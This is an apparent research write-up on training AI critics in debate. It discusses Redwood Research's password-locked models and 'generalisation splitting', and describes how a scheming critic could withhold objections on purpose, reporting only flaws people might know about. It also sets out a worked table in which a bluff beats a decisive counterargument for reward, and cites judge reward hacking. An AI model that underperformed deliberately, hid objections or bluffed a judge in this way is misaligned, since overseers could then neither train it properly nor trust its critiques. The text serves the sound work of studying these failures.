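Training a critic to use one missing counterargument is much more valuable if it also leads the critic to use others. Redwood Research suggests that training on one avoided behaviour might make the model less inclined to underperform in general, so it would try other behaviours it had been avoiding. Training would then reinforce those, and the process would continue. To stop this, a scheming model would have to reveal some hidden behaviours while consistently withholding the rest.

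Redwood Research's earlier experiments offer partial support. They used models trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Examples of good performance usually restored the hidden ability, even on somewhat different tasks. Reinforcement learning without such examples also worked reasonably efficiently, but not enough to suggest a rapid cascade. These models probably didn't understand that they were underperforming, so they may be a poor guide to a model that underperforms on purpose.

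The self-play experiment by Brown and colleagues is less encouraging. They told debaters to answer health questions incorrectly, and training on other subjects alone barely improved those answers. Without the instruction, the improvement carried over almost perfectly. When half the training questions were about health, accuracy recovered at the same rate on both sets of questions. Brown and colleagues call the lack of transfer "generalisation splitting". If it also affects critics, repairing one omission may leave others untouched, and a developer who doesn't know which topics are affected won't know which questions to add to the training.

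Redwood Research recommends inserting flaws into AI systems' work and into the other debater's arguments, and training critics to point them out. Developers can do this without first finding out what a critic is hiding. However, a scheming critic could learn to report the flaws that people might know about and stay quiet about those it was confident no person would find. It would have to tell them apart very reliably, because if it mistakenly withheld an objection to a flaw that people had inserted, they could train it on that objection. This might also weaken its reluctance to raise others.

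### Why the judge has to reward truth

All of these methods make it easier to find arguments that earn more reward. Buhl and colleagues warn that exploration guarantees are much less useful if the reward function is bad, because more exploration may then not lead to better outcomes. In the worked example, suppose that the critic first finds the decisive counterargument and then a bluff that beats any answer 92% of the time. At each stage, the critic always uses the best reply it has found:

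| Critic's best reply so far | True answer wins | False answer wins | True answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary criticism | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| Decisive counterargument, where it applies | 60% | 10% | +50 points |
| Bluff against any answer | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Once the critic discovers the counterargument, honesty is the better strategy for the proposer. Once it discovers the bluff, true and false answers are equally likely to win, so the proposer no longer has any reason to prefer the truth. But the critic earns more reward by switching to the bluff, which wins 92% of debates against false answers, while the counterargument wins 90%. A test for unused reward would therefore score a critic that had not found the bluff as worse than one that had.

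Kenton and colleagues saw a related problem when they changed how the judge gave rewards. They asked it to choose the better of two solutions to the same problem, hoping that the comparison would make it harder to fool. This trained the model towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but the judge was responding to things other than correctness, and reward hacking happened faster than when it judged one solution at a time. The experiment had no critic, but it shows that training can optimise a reward more effectively and still produce worse answers.

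*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses learning through debate mathematically and finds that noise in even an honest judge's feedback, or slightly wrong assumptions in the learner's model, can reduce accuracy disproportionately. It also finds that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate. This suggests rewarding a critic for helping the judge reach the right verdict, though the developer would then need some other way to tell which verdict was right.

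Developers can test the judge on questions with known answers before they widen the critic's search. These tests should include true answers and the most persuasive false objections developers can find. For questions without known answers, they can give the critic more freedom where people or programs can check its objections, for instance by running code or looking up a library version.
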